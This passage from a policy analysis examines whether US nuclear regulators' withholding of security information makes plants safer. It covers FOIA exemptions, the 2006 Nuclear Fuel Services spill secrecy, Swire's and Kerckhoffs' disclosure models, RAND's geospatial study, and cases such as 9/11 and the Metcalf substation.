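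Several exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act could support withholding nuclear security information. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold, including Safeguards Information. Exemption 5 protects drafts and internal advice, though usually not the facts in them. Exemption 7 covers some records compiled for law enforcement, including those whose release could endanger someone's life. In 2003 a federal court in Utah relied on Exemption 7 to let the government withhold maps of the flooding that would follow a breach of the Hoover or Glen Canyon dams.

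For papers that come from licensees, the NRC relies mainly on Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. Its regulations treat a company's letters about physical protection as commercial, even when their contents would not seem commercial to an ordinary reader. In 1974, before section 147 existed, a federal court in Indiana refused to give opponents of a planned reactor detailed security information that the government had withheld under this exemption. When the task force wrote, the usual test was whether disclosure would harm the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court dropped the competitive harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now qualifies if the company actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance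 of privacy.

Exemption 2 was a weak basis for withholding security information because its wording, "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency", suggests routine office matters. But since 1981, some courts had let agencies use it for internal documents that might help people evade the law, a reading lawyers called "high 2". The task force recommended it for the NRC's own analyses of plant security and for some inspection reports. One attraction was that once an agency found a risk of evasion, it did not have to weigh the public's interest in the information. The task force warned, however, that courts might stop accepting this use of the exemption.

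The Supreme Court rejected the "high 2" reading of the Freedom of Information Act's Exemption 2 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, a resident of the Puget Sound area of Washington State, had asked for data and maps showing how far the damage from an explosion at a naval munitions depot might reach. The Navy refused, citing "high 2". The court held, by eight votes to one, that Exemption 2 covers only records about employee relations and human resources. The NRC can still withhold a security analysis that is classified, contains Safeguards Information or fits another exemption, but it can no longer use Exemption 2 to withhold one that is merely sensitive.

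An agency may also argue that harmless facts become harmful when combined, which lawyers call the mosaic theory. The task force thought this argument could support any of the exemptions, and a court had accepted it for data on seaport cargo inspections. But the task force understood that agencies used the theory sparingly. Neither the theory nor any exemption is much help once information is widely available.

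The NRC has a reason to be cautious about what it publishes, because if staff post a drawing online, they will find it very hard to withhold the same drawing from someone who asks for it later. The task force concluded that it was better to withhold a sensitive document at the screening stage than to release it.

Screening was also cruder than a review under the Act. Staff who found sensitive content in a document generally kept the whole document off the website. If someone requested it under the Act, however, staff had to review it line by line and release whatever they could separate from the exempt parts. A neighbour of Alder Point who cannot find a fire protection report online but knows it exists may therefore be able to get most of it by requesting it.

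### The uranium spill at Nuclear Fuel Services

Nuclear Fuel Services makes fuel for the Navy's reactors in Erwin, Tennessee. On March 6, 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked into a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous materials, and spilled onto the floor. The solution could have collected in a nearby elevator pit. Enough of this uranium in one place can start a chain reaction and give people nearby a dangerous dose of radiation. No chain reaction occurred, and World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* reported that no workers were hurt.

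The public knew nothing about it. In August 2004, at the request of the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors, the NRC had adopted a policy of marking information about the company "Official Use Only". The policy also covered BWX Technologies in Virginia, the only other company with a licence to make and store highly enriched uranium. According to CBS News, the NRC sealed every document about the two companies, including papers about the policy itself and more than 1,740 documents from its public archive.

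Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), a summary of a New York Times report, said that the spill kept the plant closed for seven months and that the NRC then changed the company's licence by an order dated February 21, 2007. The order gave members of the public 20 days to request a hearing, but the NRC marked it "Official Use Only", so the public could not read it and nobody requested a hearing. If the 20 days ran from the date of the order, they had expired before the public knew about the spill.

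The spill became public in April 2007, 13 months after it happened, because the NRC included it in its annual report to Congress on serious incidents. In May the Associated Press reported the secrecy policy. On July 3 Representatives John Dingell, who led the House committee that oversees the NRC, and Bart Stupak, who led the committee's investigations panel, urged the commission to reconsider the policy. By July 19 the commission had published the order, which identified no current security issues, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill* (2007).

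The NRC abandoned the policy on August 31, 2007, and replaced it with the one it used for its other licensees. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce said that the old policy had prevented the public from exercising its legal right to a hearing. Staff then had about 1,900 documents to review, which was expected to take until at least May 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC to release documents*. Ramsey (2019), an NRC project manager, wrote in an e-mail that staff had redacted and published only a subset, including inspection reports and enforcement actions, so that the public would have a record of what the NRC had done.

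The plant in Erwin holds material that someone could use in a nuclear weapon, and some of its work is for the Navy, so some information about it did need protection. But documents were labelled according to the company they concerned, whatever they contained, so the label covered a leak and a licence change as well as a guard plan. Reyes's guidance was based on content and would probably have produced a better result, but it applied only to power reactors. Staff using it might have withheld details of the spill until the company had fixed the problem, and then published them.

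The secrecy of the policy made matters worse by bringing the withholding close to a deep secret in Pozen's sense. It was not completely deep, because a footnote to Reyes's October 2004 paper mentioned the Office of Naval Reactors' request and named both companies. A very attentive reader could have learned from it that a label existed, but not that the label would hide an accident.

### Fifty-six labels

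"Official Use Only" was one of many such markings in the federal government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that 26 agencies were using 56 different markings. Most of the agencies had no policy on who could apply them.

President Obama tried to replace the labels with a single system, Controlled Unclassified Information, through Executive Order 13556 in November 2010, and put the National Archives in charge of it. Under the order, agencies may use the new marking only for information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy already requires or permits them to control, and must leave it off if there is significant doubt about whether the information qualifies. An internal guidance paper such as SECY-04-0191 would probably not justify the marking by itself, so the NRC would also have to cite its regulation on confidential information.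 The marking does not affect whether agencies must release a document under the Freedom of Information Act.

The NRC was still using its own label, SUNSI, 15 years after the order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Control of Security-Related Sensitive Unclassified Nonsafeguards Information* (2017) revised the guidance for companies that handle radioactive materials but kept the term. The label also appears in an NRC notice of December 30, 2025, about proposed licence changes at six nuclear plants, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Eyes Safe Changes at Six Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), a summary on a website that tracks federal notices. Anyone who needed SUNSI to take part in those proceedings had to request access by January 9, 2026, ten days after the notice appeared.

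## The argument for secrecy, premise by premise

The NRC's withholding rules, from Safeguards Information down to SUNSI, depend on the same argument. Withholding a piece of security information makes a plant safer if four things are true:

1. Attackers do not already have the information.
2. They cannot get it cheaply elsewhere.
3. Having it would raise their chance of success or help them choose a target.
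4. Withholding it does not weaken the defence by more than it hinders the attackers.

Section 147 leaves out the fourth premise: someone applying it never has to ask whether secrecy might leave the plant worse defended.

### What attackers know and what they could find out

The NRC's standard, the design basis threat, allows for well-informed attackers, since an employee may be helping them and could tell them where the guards stand. Many honest people also know where the guards stand, including former guards and contractors. Roger Johnston worked on a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that looked for flaws in locks, seals and other security devices. He argues in *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* that the more security staff an organisation has, the more likely news of a weakness is to leak, on purpose or by accident.

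A defender of secrecy can answer that a planning assumption is not a forecast. Engineers design buildings for severe earthquakes without expecting one every year, and many groups that might attack a reactor have nobody inside it. That seems right to me, but the assumption still limits what secrecy can be for. If the guards at Alder Point can defeat attackers who have an insider, secrecy gives the plant some extra margin. If they can't, the plant relies partly on the attackers' ignorance, which is security through obscurity, and does not meet the NRC's standard.

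Attackers may also be able to learn some of what is withheld by looking at the site. The political scientists Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, give the example of chemical plants. The US government withheld the plants' reports on how an accident could affect the surrounding area, but the trucks and rail cars entering them had hazard labels on their sides. At a nuclear plant, anyone driving past can see the fence and the gatehouse.

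Even available information can be slow or risky to collect. Someone who spends a month watching a plant may attract police attention that downloading a drawing probably wouldn't. Shapiro and Siegel modelled a race in which a government and a terrorist group both search for weaknesses. A longer search might turn up a better target, but it requires the group to keep people in the field and gives the government more time to find and fix the same weakness. Secrecy can therefore be useful even if a determined group would eventually find what it wanted. To judge roughly whether attackers probably know something already, Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking whether a casual observer could see it and whether a directed internet search would find it.

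### Whether the information would help them

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001), a law professor who had been President Clinton's chief adviser on privacy, compared a high wall with a pit covered with leaves. The pit works only on people who don't know it is there, so publishing its location ruins the defence. Publishing the existence of the wall does not ruin it, because attackers can already see it from far away, and knowing about it may persuade them not to attack.

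A nuclear plant has both kinds of defense. Open ground in front of a guard tower, like the wall, still works when attackers know about it, while a concealed firing position, like the pit, depends more on secrecy. But secrecy can help protect a wall too, because attackers who know its thickness also know how much explosive to bring. It therefore makes sense that the NRC's 2002 criteria listed wall thickness among the information to withhold.

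Information can also help attackers choose a target without telling them how to attack it. A list of the plants that did badly in their last mock attack would contain no guard positions, but a group deciding between two reactors could still use it. The list would be much less useful if the plants had already fixed the problems.

### What secrecy costs the defence

I think the last premise is the hardest to establish, because it depends on how well the defenders behave when nobody outside is watching.

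Secrecy keeps out people who might find a flaw. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, whose work Shapiro and Siegel recount, studied the fingerprint checks that the United States used to keep known terrorists from entering the country. Using performance data from a government website, they found that a terrorist could get past the system by reducing the quality of his prints. They also found that taking prints from more fingers when a person's prints were poor would fix the flaw, even if terrorists knew exactly how the system operated. The programme's managers had not thought of this way past the system, so they had not sought experts to study it. If the government had withheld the data, the flaw would probably have lasted longer.

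Secrecy also removes pressure on owners to spend money on security. If terrorists blow up a chemical plant, its owner can expect to pay for repairs, but probably not for all the medical care and lost business in the surrounding town. An owner who looks only at profit will therefore spend too little on protection, and neighbours who do not know about the danger cannot complain.

Something like this happened with nuclear plants. Shapiro and Siegel quote a 2006 Government Accountability Office report, according to which the NRC left certain weapons out of the design basis threat because the industry considered them "prohibitively expensive to defend against". The NRC has denied that cost determined the limit of the threat. Shapiro and Siegel also say that published reports on weak defences at nuclear plants were key to overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter standards. They concede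 that a reader could have used two of the published sources, one of them a newspaper article, to infer how many attackers the plants were ready for. The same publications may therefore have helped both potential attackers and those who wanted stricter standards.

The best reply is that a government can get most of these benefits in private, by showing the flaw to a few trusted experts and ordering the owner to fix it. Shapiro and Siegel accept that this is more likely to work for a known weakness at a particular site, since the government already knows whom to tell. It works much less well for general information, where nobody knows in advance which outsider will notice something. Even at a particular site, somebody has to make the owner act. A regulator can, but Shapiro and Siegel point out that companies sometimes ignore regulations and regulators sometimes come to share the industry's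 point of view.

The case for keeping a guard's position secret is therefore strong, because the public is unlikely to think of a better place for him to stand. The case is much weaker for a plant's record of fixing defects, because public pressure could plausibly change that record.

### Kerckhoffs and the secret key

People who work on computer security often say that there is no security through obscurity. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, a value that the users choose and can change, has to stay secret.

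His reason was practical. Armies lose equipment and spies steal it, and the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* adds that an enemy can learn a design through mistakes or reverse engineering. A design is also harder to replace than a key, because everyone who uses the system has to switch to the new design, whereas a user who loses a key can pick another.

The owner of a key can also calculate how much protection it gives. A key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Someone testing a trillion of them per second would need around 10^19 years to try them all, and each extra digit would double the time. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a secret design, because its owner doesn't know how clever the attackers are or whether one of them has already worked out the design.

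Some nuclear security information is a bit like a key, in that it can be changed after it leaks. If attackers learn the times of tonight's patrols, the plant can change them tomorrow. Swire similarly argues that a defender who keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones in unpredictable places makes an attacker's map useless. Other information is more like a design, which is hard to change. Alder Point cannot move its cooling pumps every time a drawing leaks, so it has to assume that attackers may know where they are.

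Still, a patrol schedule is a poor key, because there are only so many sensible routes and someone with binoculars can rule most of them out. A plant can't reach the standard that Kerckhoffs set for ciphers, because no physical defence is as hard to defeat as a good key is to guess. His principle also requires only that the designer assume the enemy has the design, and a plant's owner can make that assumption without publishing the drawings.

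### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argues that soldiers and programmers disagree so completely about secrecy because each group is right about its own work. His model classifies disclosures by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders. Each amount of help can be high or low, so there are four cases.

In what he calls the open source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. The military case is the reverse. If disclosure helps neither side much, the information belongs to the public domain, and if it helps both a lot, he calls the case information sharing. Three examples fit fairly easily:

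| Information | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard positions at one plant | High | Low | Military |
| Flaw in widely used software, once a fix exists | Low if attackers would find it anyway | High, since every user has to install the fix | Open source |
| Fence visible from the road | Low | Low | Public domain |

Secrecy helps guards more than software mainly because attackers get fewer tries against guards. It works best in the extreme case, which Swire calls a first-time attack. Swire explains that secrecy loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. A hacker can probe a program thousands of times from home, at almost no cost. People who storm a reactor will probably get one attempt, and some of them may die in it.

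How much attackers learn from each attempt also depends on the defence. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights this amount, which Swire calls L. After one attacker falls into a pit, the next knows where it is, but a group can walk past a hidden camera several times and learn nothing about it, so secrecy about cameras lasts longer.

The software example is less simple than the table suggests. Swire imagined a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which would make it freeze for good. The security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run a program as many times as he needs. Swire answered that this is not always possible, for instance when the program runs on somebody else's machine and the attacker can reach it only occasionally. Their exchange appears in Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*. A plant's control software, on an isolated computer,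 is closer to the case Swire described. If a flaw has no fix yet, disclosure may help attackers a great deal, so researchers normally give the manufacturer time to repair it before they publish.

The fence is an easy case only when the information is about what people can see. The fault in Alder Point's fence alarm is invisible from the road. Telling other plants with the same alarm about the fault helps defenders, but telling everyone also helps attackers. This is the information sharing case, which the model does not settle because its effects are given only as high or low, not as numbers.

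I think the model's most useful implication for nuclear plants is about communication. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders less where they can identify one another reliably and a hierarchy can put better defences in place. A software company with millions of customers has no way of warning only the honest ones, whereas the NRC knows every licensee, can write to each in confidence and can order repairs. That favours keeping the details of the alarm secret, provided that the NRC actually writes to the licensees and checks the repairs.

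In a message that Farber (2004) forwarded to a mailing list as *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, David Byrden objected that Swire posed the problem as if disclosure had to cover every detail, which hardly anyone asks for. The neighbour of Alder Point could learn that the plant had an alarm fault and repaired it within a month, without learning where on the fence the fault was.

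### Showing strength and hiding weakness

Game theorists treat an attack as a contest in which each side considers the other's likely choice. Their results support openness more than one might expect, because visible defences may deter attackers. According to *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, researchers commonly accept that a government can do better by showing its defences first to influence which target terrorists choose. If a reactor is visibly hard to attack, a group may choose a less dangerous target.

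This works only if the government knows roughly what the attackers want. A group that cares about symbolism might ignore the obvious targets and attack a small research reactor in a capital city. The *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) gives each site separate numbers for the government's loss and the terrorists' gain. Attackers may also respond to visible guards by bringing more people. Shapiro and Siegel mention a model by Jun Zhuang and Vicki Bier that allows for this response, because terrorists in it choose how much effort to make, not only whether to attack.

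Fixing a hidden weakness can reveal it. Suppose two plants look the same from outside, but one of them, Alder Point, has a weak spot. Sending ten more guards there would reduce the damage from an attack, but it would also show anyone watching which plant to attack. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, found that keeping the secret generally matters more than strengthening the weaker site if an extra guard does no more good there than elsewhere. The defender then spreads its guards the same way whether or not there is a weak spot, which game theorists call pooling. If an extra guard does more good at the weaker site, it may be worth sending more guards there even though attackers will notice.

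A regulator that orders every plant to add the same patrols is pooling, whatever its reasons. This leaves the weak plant weaker than it needs to be.

If plants with good results publish them and plants with bad results stay silent, attackers can infer which plants are weak. A regulator that wants to hide its weakest plant therefore has to withhold the equivalent information about the strong ones too. One way to do that is to publish only national totals. A neighbour who reads that most plants passed learns something about the regulator's programme, but she can't tell whether the plant near her was one of them.

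Shapiro and Siegel used this kind of game to model whether a government should publish details of a site. Publishing makes it more likely that terrorists know about the site, but may also help the government defend it. They found that the government should publish when the chance that terrorists already know is above a certain threshold, and that the threshold is lower when publication greatly improves the defence. With several sites, the calculation is more complicated because better protection at the terrorists' preferred target can send them to their second choice, which the government may value more.

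### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what the dispute about secrecy turns on. Let *f* be the chance that a plant fixes a weakness before anyone attacks, and let *s* be the attackers' chance of success if it does not. Assume that a weakness is useless to attackers once the plant has fixed it. If an attack comes, its chance of success through this weakness is

(1 − *f*) × *s*

and secrecy is better if the result is lower under secrecy. The following numbers are invented:

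| Policy | *f* | *s* | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Openness, and the plant responds well | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Openness, and the plant responds poorly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

Publication doubles the attackers' chance of success, so it must at least halve the chance that the weakness stays open. That chance is 0.5 under secrecy and would have to fall to 0.25, so the break-even value of *f* is 0.75. People who agree about how useful the information is to terrorists can still disagree about secrecy if they differ on whether public pressure will produce repairs.

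The same formula applies when a premise fails. If attackers already know about the weakness, *s* is 0.6 under either policy, and secrecy can help only if publicity would slow the repair. If there is a 50% chance that the secret leaks, *s* under secrecy averages 0.45, and the risk under secrecy rises from 0.15 to 0.225.

The table leaves out a policy in which the regulator keeps the weakness secret but makes the plant fix it as reliably as public pressure would. Then *f* is 0.8, *s* is still 0.3, and the risk is 0.06, lower than under any policy in the table. This is the strongest case for the way the NRC works, but it depends on a value of *f* that outsiders can't observe.

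The calculation assumes an attack is already under way, so it leaves out deterrence. If openness reduced the likelihood of an attack by more than three-eighths, it would be better than secrecy even when the plant responds poorly. But publishing an unrepaired weakness seems more likely to attract attackers than deter them. If it increased the likelihood of an attack by more than a quarter, secrecy would be better even when the plant responds well.

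The calculation also leaves out the time needed to fix a fault. Johnston notes that a software company can send out a fix over the internet, but physical security upgrades often take a long time to develop and install and can be quite expensive. If a new fence takes a year, attackers who read about the old one have a year to use what they know. The calculation also leaves out the size of the damage, other plants with the same fault, and any value people place on knowing about a danger near their homes.

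A more detailed method for deciding what to disclose is not necessarily more reliable. Johnston admits that the weights in his method are debatable and that "quantified ambiguity is still ambiguity". He scores a weakness on 18 factors, such as how obvious it is and how many organisations share it, and converts the total into a percentage. He recommends full publication above 75 percent and none below 12 percent, with six levels in between that vary the detail and the audience. A flaw in civilian satellite navigation scored 69 percent, enough for a public account with some details missing. A weakness in the protection of an imaginary university's goat scored 29 percent, so he would tell only the people who look after the goat. He gives extra points for disclosure when a defence relies heavily on secrecy, because he thinks its managers will otherwise trust the secret and do nothing.

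### Secrecy that protects the institution

Organisations also have reasons for secrecy other than stopping attackers. Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates a company's security motives from its competitive ones. A government agency has no competitors in that sense, but it has a reputation to protect. Swire argued that agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret about computer security than is good for society, because they face no market test. Johnston observed that bureaucracies often treat a new security measure as an admission of past negligence, so managers are reluctant even to fix the problem.

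Some evidence suggests that officials think about blame. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 homeland security officials, most of them in federal, state or local government. Forty percent said they gave "a lot" of weight to possible political backlash when deciding whether to share information. Fifty-three percent thought backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness that somebody later attacked. Sixty percent thought that changes in information control since 2000 had either reduced the public's safety from terrorism or left it unchanged. The officials were graduates of a single training centre, and the survey was not about the NRC, so it shows only that the motive is common. Officials also have more reason to fear blame for an attack that follows a disclosure than for one that follows a repair delayed by secrecy, because hardly anyone will trace an attack to the delay.

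Motives for secrecy are hard to prove and often mixed, since a report of a broken alarm can both help a burglar and embarrass the plant manager. Testing whether the security reason is enough by itself is more practical. An outsider, or preferably someone allowed to read the document, can ask what an attacker could do today with the information that he could not do without it. If nobody can name anything, the secrecy is not protecting the defence. If somebody can, the next questions are whether the reason will expire, for example when the plant repairs the alarm, and whether the agency then releases the report.

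Another way to test whether an agency is using secrecy to protect itself is to ask whether it would have published the information if it had been flattering. This test works better after a weakness has been repaired, when publishing a bad result is about as harmless as publishing a good one. An agency that still publishes only good results at that point is probably protecting itself. Before the repair, the test identifies some cases of self-protection, but it is unfair to an agency with a good reason to hide weaknesses and show strengths.

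The gap in Alder Point's fence passes the test until the plant repairs it, and the details of the alarm fault pass until other plants with the same alarm have replaced theirs. If Alder Point did take eight months to fix its fence, that fact would be useful outside the plant only to people who live nearby.

The argument for secrecy mostly fails in the case of the 2006 uranium spill at Nuclear Fuel Services. Some details of the equipment may have needed protection, but it is hard to see how a terrorist could have used the news of the leak or of the public's right to a hearing. The NRC adopted its secrecy policy before the spill, so it may not have been trying to hide an embarrassment, but the policy still spared the company and the agency a public hearing.

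## Evidence on whether public information helps attackers

The worked example above assumed that publishing a weakness doubles attackers' chance of success. That number was invented, and there is little evidence for estimating the real one.

To show that a public document helped an attacker, someone would have to establish that the attacker looked for the information, could not have got it as easily elsewhere, and chose a different target or achieved a different result because of it. These conditions roughly match the first three premises of the argument for secrecy. Captured papers and confessions can show what attackers were interested in. Showing that a document made a difference is much harder, because nobody can rerun the attack without it.

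### Al-Qaeda's manuals and the 80% claim

Al-Qaeda's instructors took research seriously. *Al Qaeda's Operational Intelligence* (Ilardi, 2008) quotes a manual that defines intelligence work as the "scientific pre-examination of targets", meant to identify the right target and the best means of attacking it. The instructors presumably wanted recruits to read whatever they could find. But the manual is evidence only of what they taught, and recruits may have acted differently.

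Officials and commentators often repeat a line from a manual found in May 2000 in the Manchester, England, home of a suspected al-Qaeda member. According to the manual, someone using public sources openly and legally can gather "at least 80% of information about the enemy". A newsletter article from the National Security Agency, the US agency that intercepts communications, quotes this line and paraphrases it to mean that adversaries could know "exactly what we plan to do" without stealing a single document. The article is available in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*. Its paraphrase goes well beyond the manual's claim, since 80% is not everything and information about an enemy includes a lot besides his plans.

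The manual's sentence also does not support another popular version of the claim, that 80% of the information *needed for an attack* is public. It gives no basis for the number, and a percentage doesn't show which facts matter. The remaining 20% could include where the guards stand. The manual is good evidence that al-Qaeda's instructors valued open sources, but it does little to show that any particular document helps an attacker.

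Captured diagrams of a reactor would be more direct evidence. President Bush said in his January 2002 State of the Union address that US forces had found "diagrams of American nuclear power plants" in Afghanistan, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Troops Uncovered Diagrams for Major U.S. Targets, Bush Says*. When the environmental group Greenpeace asked the NRC about the claim two years later, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan replied in a letter that he had repeatedly told officials he "was aware of no evidence" for it, according to Greenpeace's *Bush Administration Forced to Back Away from Claims About Al-Qaeda Nuclear Threats*. The White House backed off the president's statement after Greenpeace released the letter, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *What Does It Take to Make Page One Around Here?* (2004).

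McGaffigan was not enthusiastic about openness, as his comments on Reyes's guidance later that year showed. His letter doesn't prove there were no diagrams. Even a real diagram would have shown only that al-Qaeda was interested, not where the diagram came from or whether it was useful.

There is better evidence that al-Qaeda followed the news and adapted to it. The Los Angeles Times (2002) described a CIA report in which captured fighters said that operatives had changed their practices after learning about Pentagon capabilities from the press. Intelligence officials also said that operatives had stopped using telephones after a release of highly classified information. If these accounts are right, disclosure changed what al-Qaeda did, but the officials who passed them on wanted to stop leaks and so had a motive to stress the damage. The case also concerns interception methods, which outsiders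 cannot observe as they can the exterior of a building, so it supports secrecy for information they have no other way to find out.

### RAND counts the useful databases

After September 11, 2001, many federal agencies took maps and images off their websites, and the NRC took down its whole site. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies maps and imagery analysis to the US military, asked the research organization RAND whether such maps and images would help an attacker. John Baker and seven colleagues at RAND studied the question in 2002 and 2003 and published their work as *Mapping the Risks* (2004).

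The researchers worked in two groups. One worked out what attackers would need to know by planning imaginary attacks on an infrastructure facility, a military installation and a site with a large public gathering, and estimating the damage. The other searched more than 5,000 websites run by 69 government agencies and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that gave out geospatial information, which describes where things are and what they are like. From these it picked the 629 databases that looked most likely to contain something sensitive about an important site.

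RAND's map experts first judged on their own which of the 629 datasets might be relevant. The group that had planned the imaginary attacks then rated how useful each would be to an attacker. Finally, the two groups checked whether an attacker could get the same information elsewhere, including by visiting the target.

| RAND's judgement | Databases | Share of 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
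| Potentially useful to an attacker, but not necessary | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful, and with few other sources | 4 | 0.6% |

RAND rated none of the databases as containing information essential to an attack. It judged that 205 databases had a small chance of adding to an attacker's general knowledge. Similar information was often easy to find elsewhere. For one offshore oil platform, the team found it on a county government's website and in a scuba diving magazine.

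The drop from 493 to 36 should concern anyone who screens documents. The map experts were asking whether a database might be relevant to an attack, which is close to the NRC's 2004 standard of usefulness to terrorists. People who had just tried to plan attacks judged far fewer databases useful.

By the time RAND looked, agencies had withdrawn all four of the databases in the last row or put them behind passwords. They had also withdrawn 35 others that RAND could assess from archived copies or descriptions. RAND rated the four as medium in significance and all 35 others lower, so the agencies had restricted the material that mattered, but most of what they restricted probably didn't need it. RAND said this may have been prudent just after the attacks, but thought the agencies should reconsider.

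### How far the RAND numbers go

People on both sides of the secrecy argument could read too much into these results, and some did. Moulton (2004), in *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, wrote that the study showed the removals to be "unnecessary and unproductive". RAND wrote more cautiously that it could not conclude either that federal geospatial information gives attackers a special benefit or that it does not.

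RAND's press release *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) applied the figure of less than 1 percent too broadly, to publicly available federal websites and databases in general. The researchers had found it among 629 databases chosen because they looked sensitive. The share across everything the government publishes is probably lower, but RAND did not draw a random sample to check.

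The ratings were also rough, as the team admitted, and the team could not open two of the four databases it rated most significant because they required passwords. The study covered only geospatial information, so it provides little evidence about documents such as a guard's training record. It excluded anything the government was already withholding for security reasons.

The most serious gap is that RAND did not consider what someone could learn by combining sources, which is the worry behind the mosaic theory. Combining scattered facts took patience in 2002. AI models that can search and summarize thousands of pages have presumably made it easier, so rating databases one at a time is now a worse guide to what an attacker could learn. Easier searching does not help an attacker find facts that nobody has posted, such as where guards are on a given night.

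### Documents compared with insiders and direct observation

RAND distinguished between choosing a target and planning an attack on it. Information for choosing a target is abundant, because power stations are nearly impossible to hide. Planning an attack requires current details about a site's layout, weak points and security practices, and RAND found that little of this information was publicly available.

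The RAND study used nuclear plants as its example of information with few alternative sources. The team found only a few sources with detailed technical information about a plant's layout and key equipment. RAND's general finding that attackers can usually get the same information elsewhere therefore applies least to the drawings that the NRC tries hardest to protect, and this is the study's best support for the NRC's practice.

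RAND thought that published data would be an attacker's second choice for most other purposes. Direct observation is more up to date and lets the attacker look for exactly what he wants to know. A database may give a single map reference for a large site without making clear which part it marks, so a careful planner would have to check in person anyway. Employees, former employees and contractors know procedures that no public document describes. Public documents matter most where they spare an attacker the risk of watching a plant or approaching its staff.

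RAND based these judgements on hypothetical attacks and did not count how often real attackers had relied on documents, insiders or their own observation.

It lists only three things as worth protecting: assessments of weaknesses by people who know the system deeply, weaknesses that will soon be gone, and security flaws that the defender can fix fairly quickly. The NRC (2006) also relied on the passage of time when it defended leaving old papers in local libraries.

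RAND also expected that attackers who lacked information about one site would often switch to another or settle for a less ambitious attack, so secrecy might protect the first site's neighbours more than the country as a whole. RAND concluded that withholding information would probably make little difference by itself but could usefully add to strong physical protection.

### The September 11 plotters

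The 9/11 Commission found that the plotters originally planned to hijack ten planes and that their targets included nuclear power plants, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *9-11 commission says plot initially involved 10 planes*.

Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers, later raised the idea again. The 9/11 Commission (2004) reported that he had considered a nuclear facility he had seen during familiarization flights near New York. The other pilots disliked the idea because they thought the airspace around the plant was restricted, so they could not scout it from the air and might be shot down on the way. Al-Qaeda's leaders had not approved the target, and it had little symbolic value. This account comes from Ramzi Binalshibh, a captured plotter whom the Commission could not question itself, so it deserves some caution.

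According to the Commission's account, Atta got the idea of attacking a reactor when he saw one from a plane. A document may have played some part that the Commission did not learn about, but a lack of information about the reactor was not among the reasons for dropping the target. One reason was that the pilots believed the reactor was defended, which fits the game theorists' point about deterrence.

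The 9/11 Commission's findings about Logan airport in Boston are just as relevant, although they don't concern reactors. In February and April 2001, a local television station broadcast investigative reports on the airport's security problems. Two of the four flights hijacked that September took off from Logan. The hijackers had booked the kind of flight they wanted, and the Commission wrote in the notes to its report that it had found no evidence that they picked particular airports or airlines. It therefore had no evidence that the broadcasts had led them to Logan.

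The evidence that disclosure does harm is often no stronger than it was at Logan, where a weakness became public and an attack followed at the same place. It took an investigation with access to the plotters' movements to show that this sequence was little evidence that the disclosure had helped them.

### Metcalf and the leaked grid study

In April 2013, gunmen shot up the Metcalf electricity substation near San Jose, California. A month or two earlier, Jon Wellinghoff, chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the reliability of the US power grid, had told his staff to identify the country's critical substations and simulate what would happen if they failed. From June to October, he and his staff showed the results to officials and power companies. FERC had 103 signed nondisclosure agreements from people in the industry, according to the Department of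 Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015).

The Wall Street Journal requested the study under the Freedom of Information Act on January 31 and February 25, 2014, as FERC later told the Senate. FERC refused, but the newspaper obtained documents about the study. In March it reported the main result, that losing nine of the country's 55,000 substations could cause long blackouts from coast to coast. It did not give key details of where the nine were, according to Morning Consult's *FERC Meeting* (2014). FERC told senators that no current employee had given the Journal the study.

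Courthouse News reported that Cheryl LaFleur, by then FERC's acting head, said the article "crosses the line from transparency to irresponsibility", but called it appropriate that the newspaper had not named the most critical substations. She later told E&E News that publishing such information "could undercut the security of the grid" (*FERC moving to protect 'sensitive' information on the grid*).

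FERC's staff were worried well before any of this reached the press. One senior official wrote that the analysis would make "a very nice road map" for an attacker. Wellinghoff told the investigators that he considered the analysis unclassified because it drew on public sources, and had shared it so that companies would protect their substations. He denied releasing specific information but admitted discussing the weaknesses in general terms with at least one journalist.

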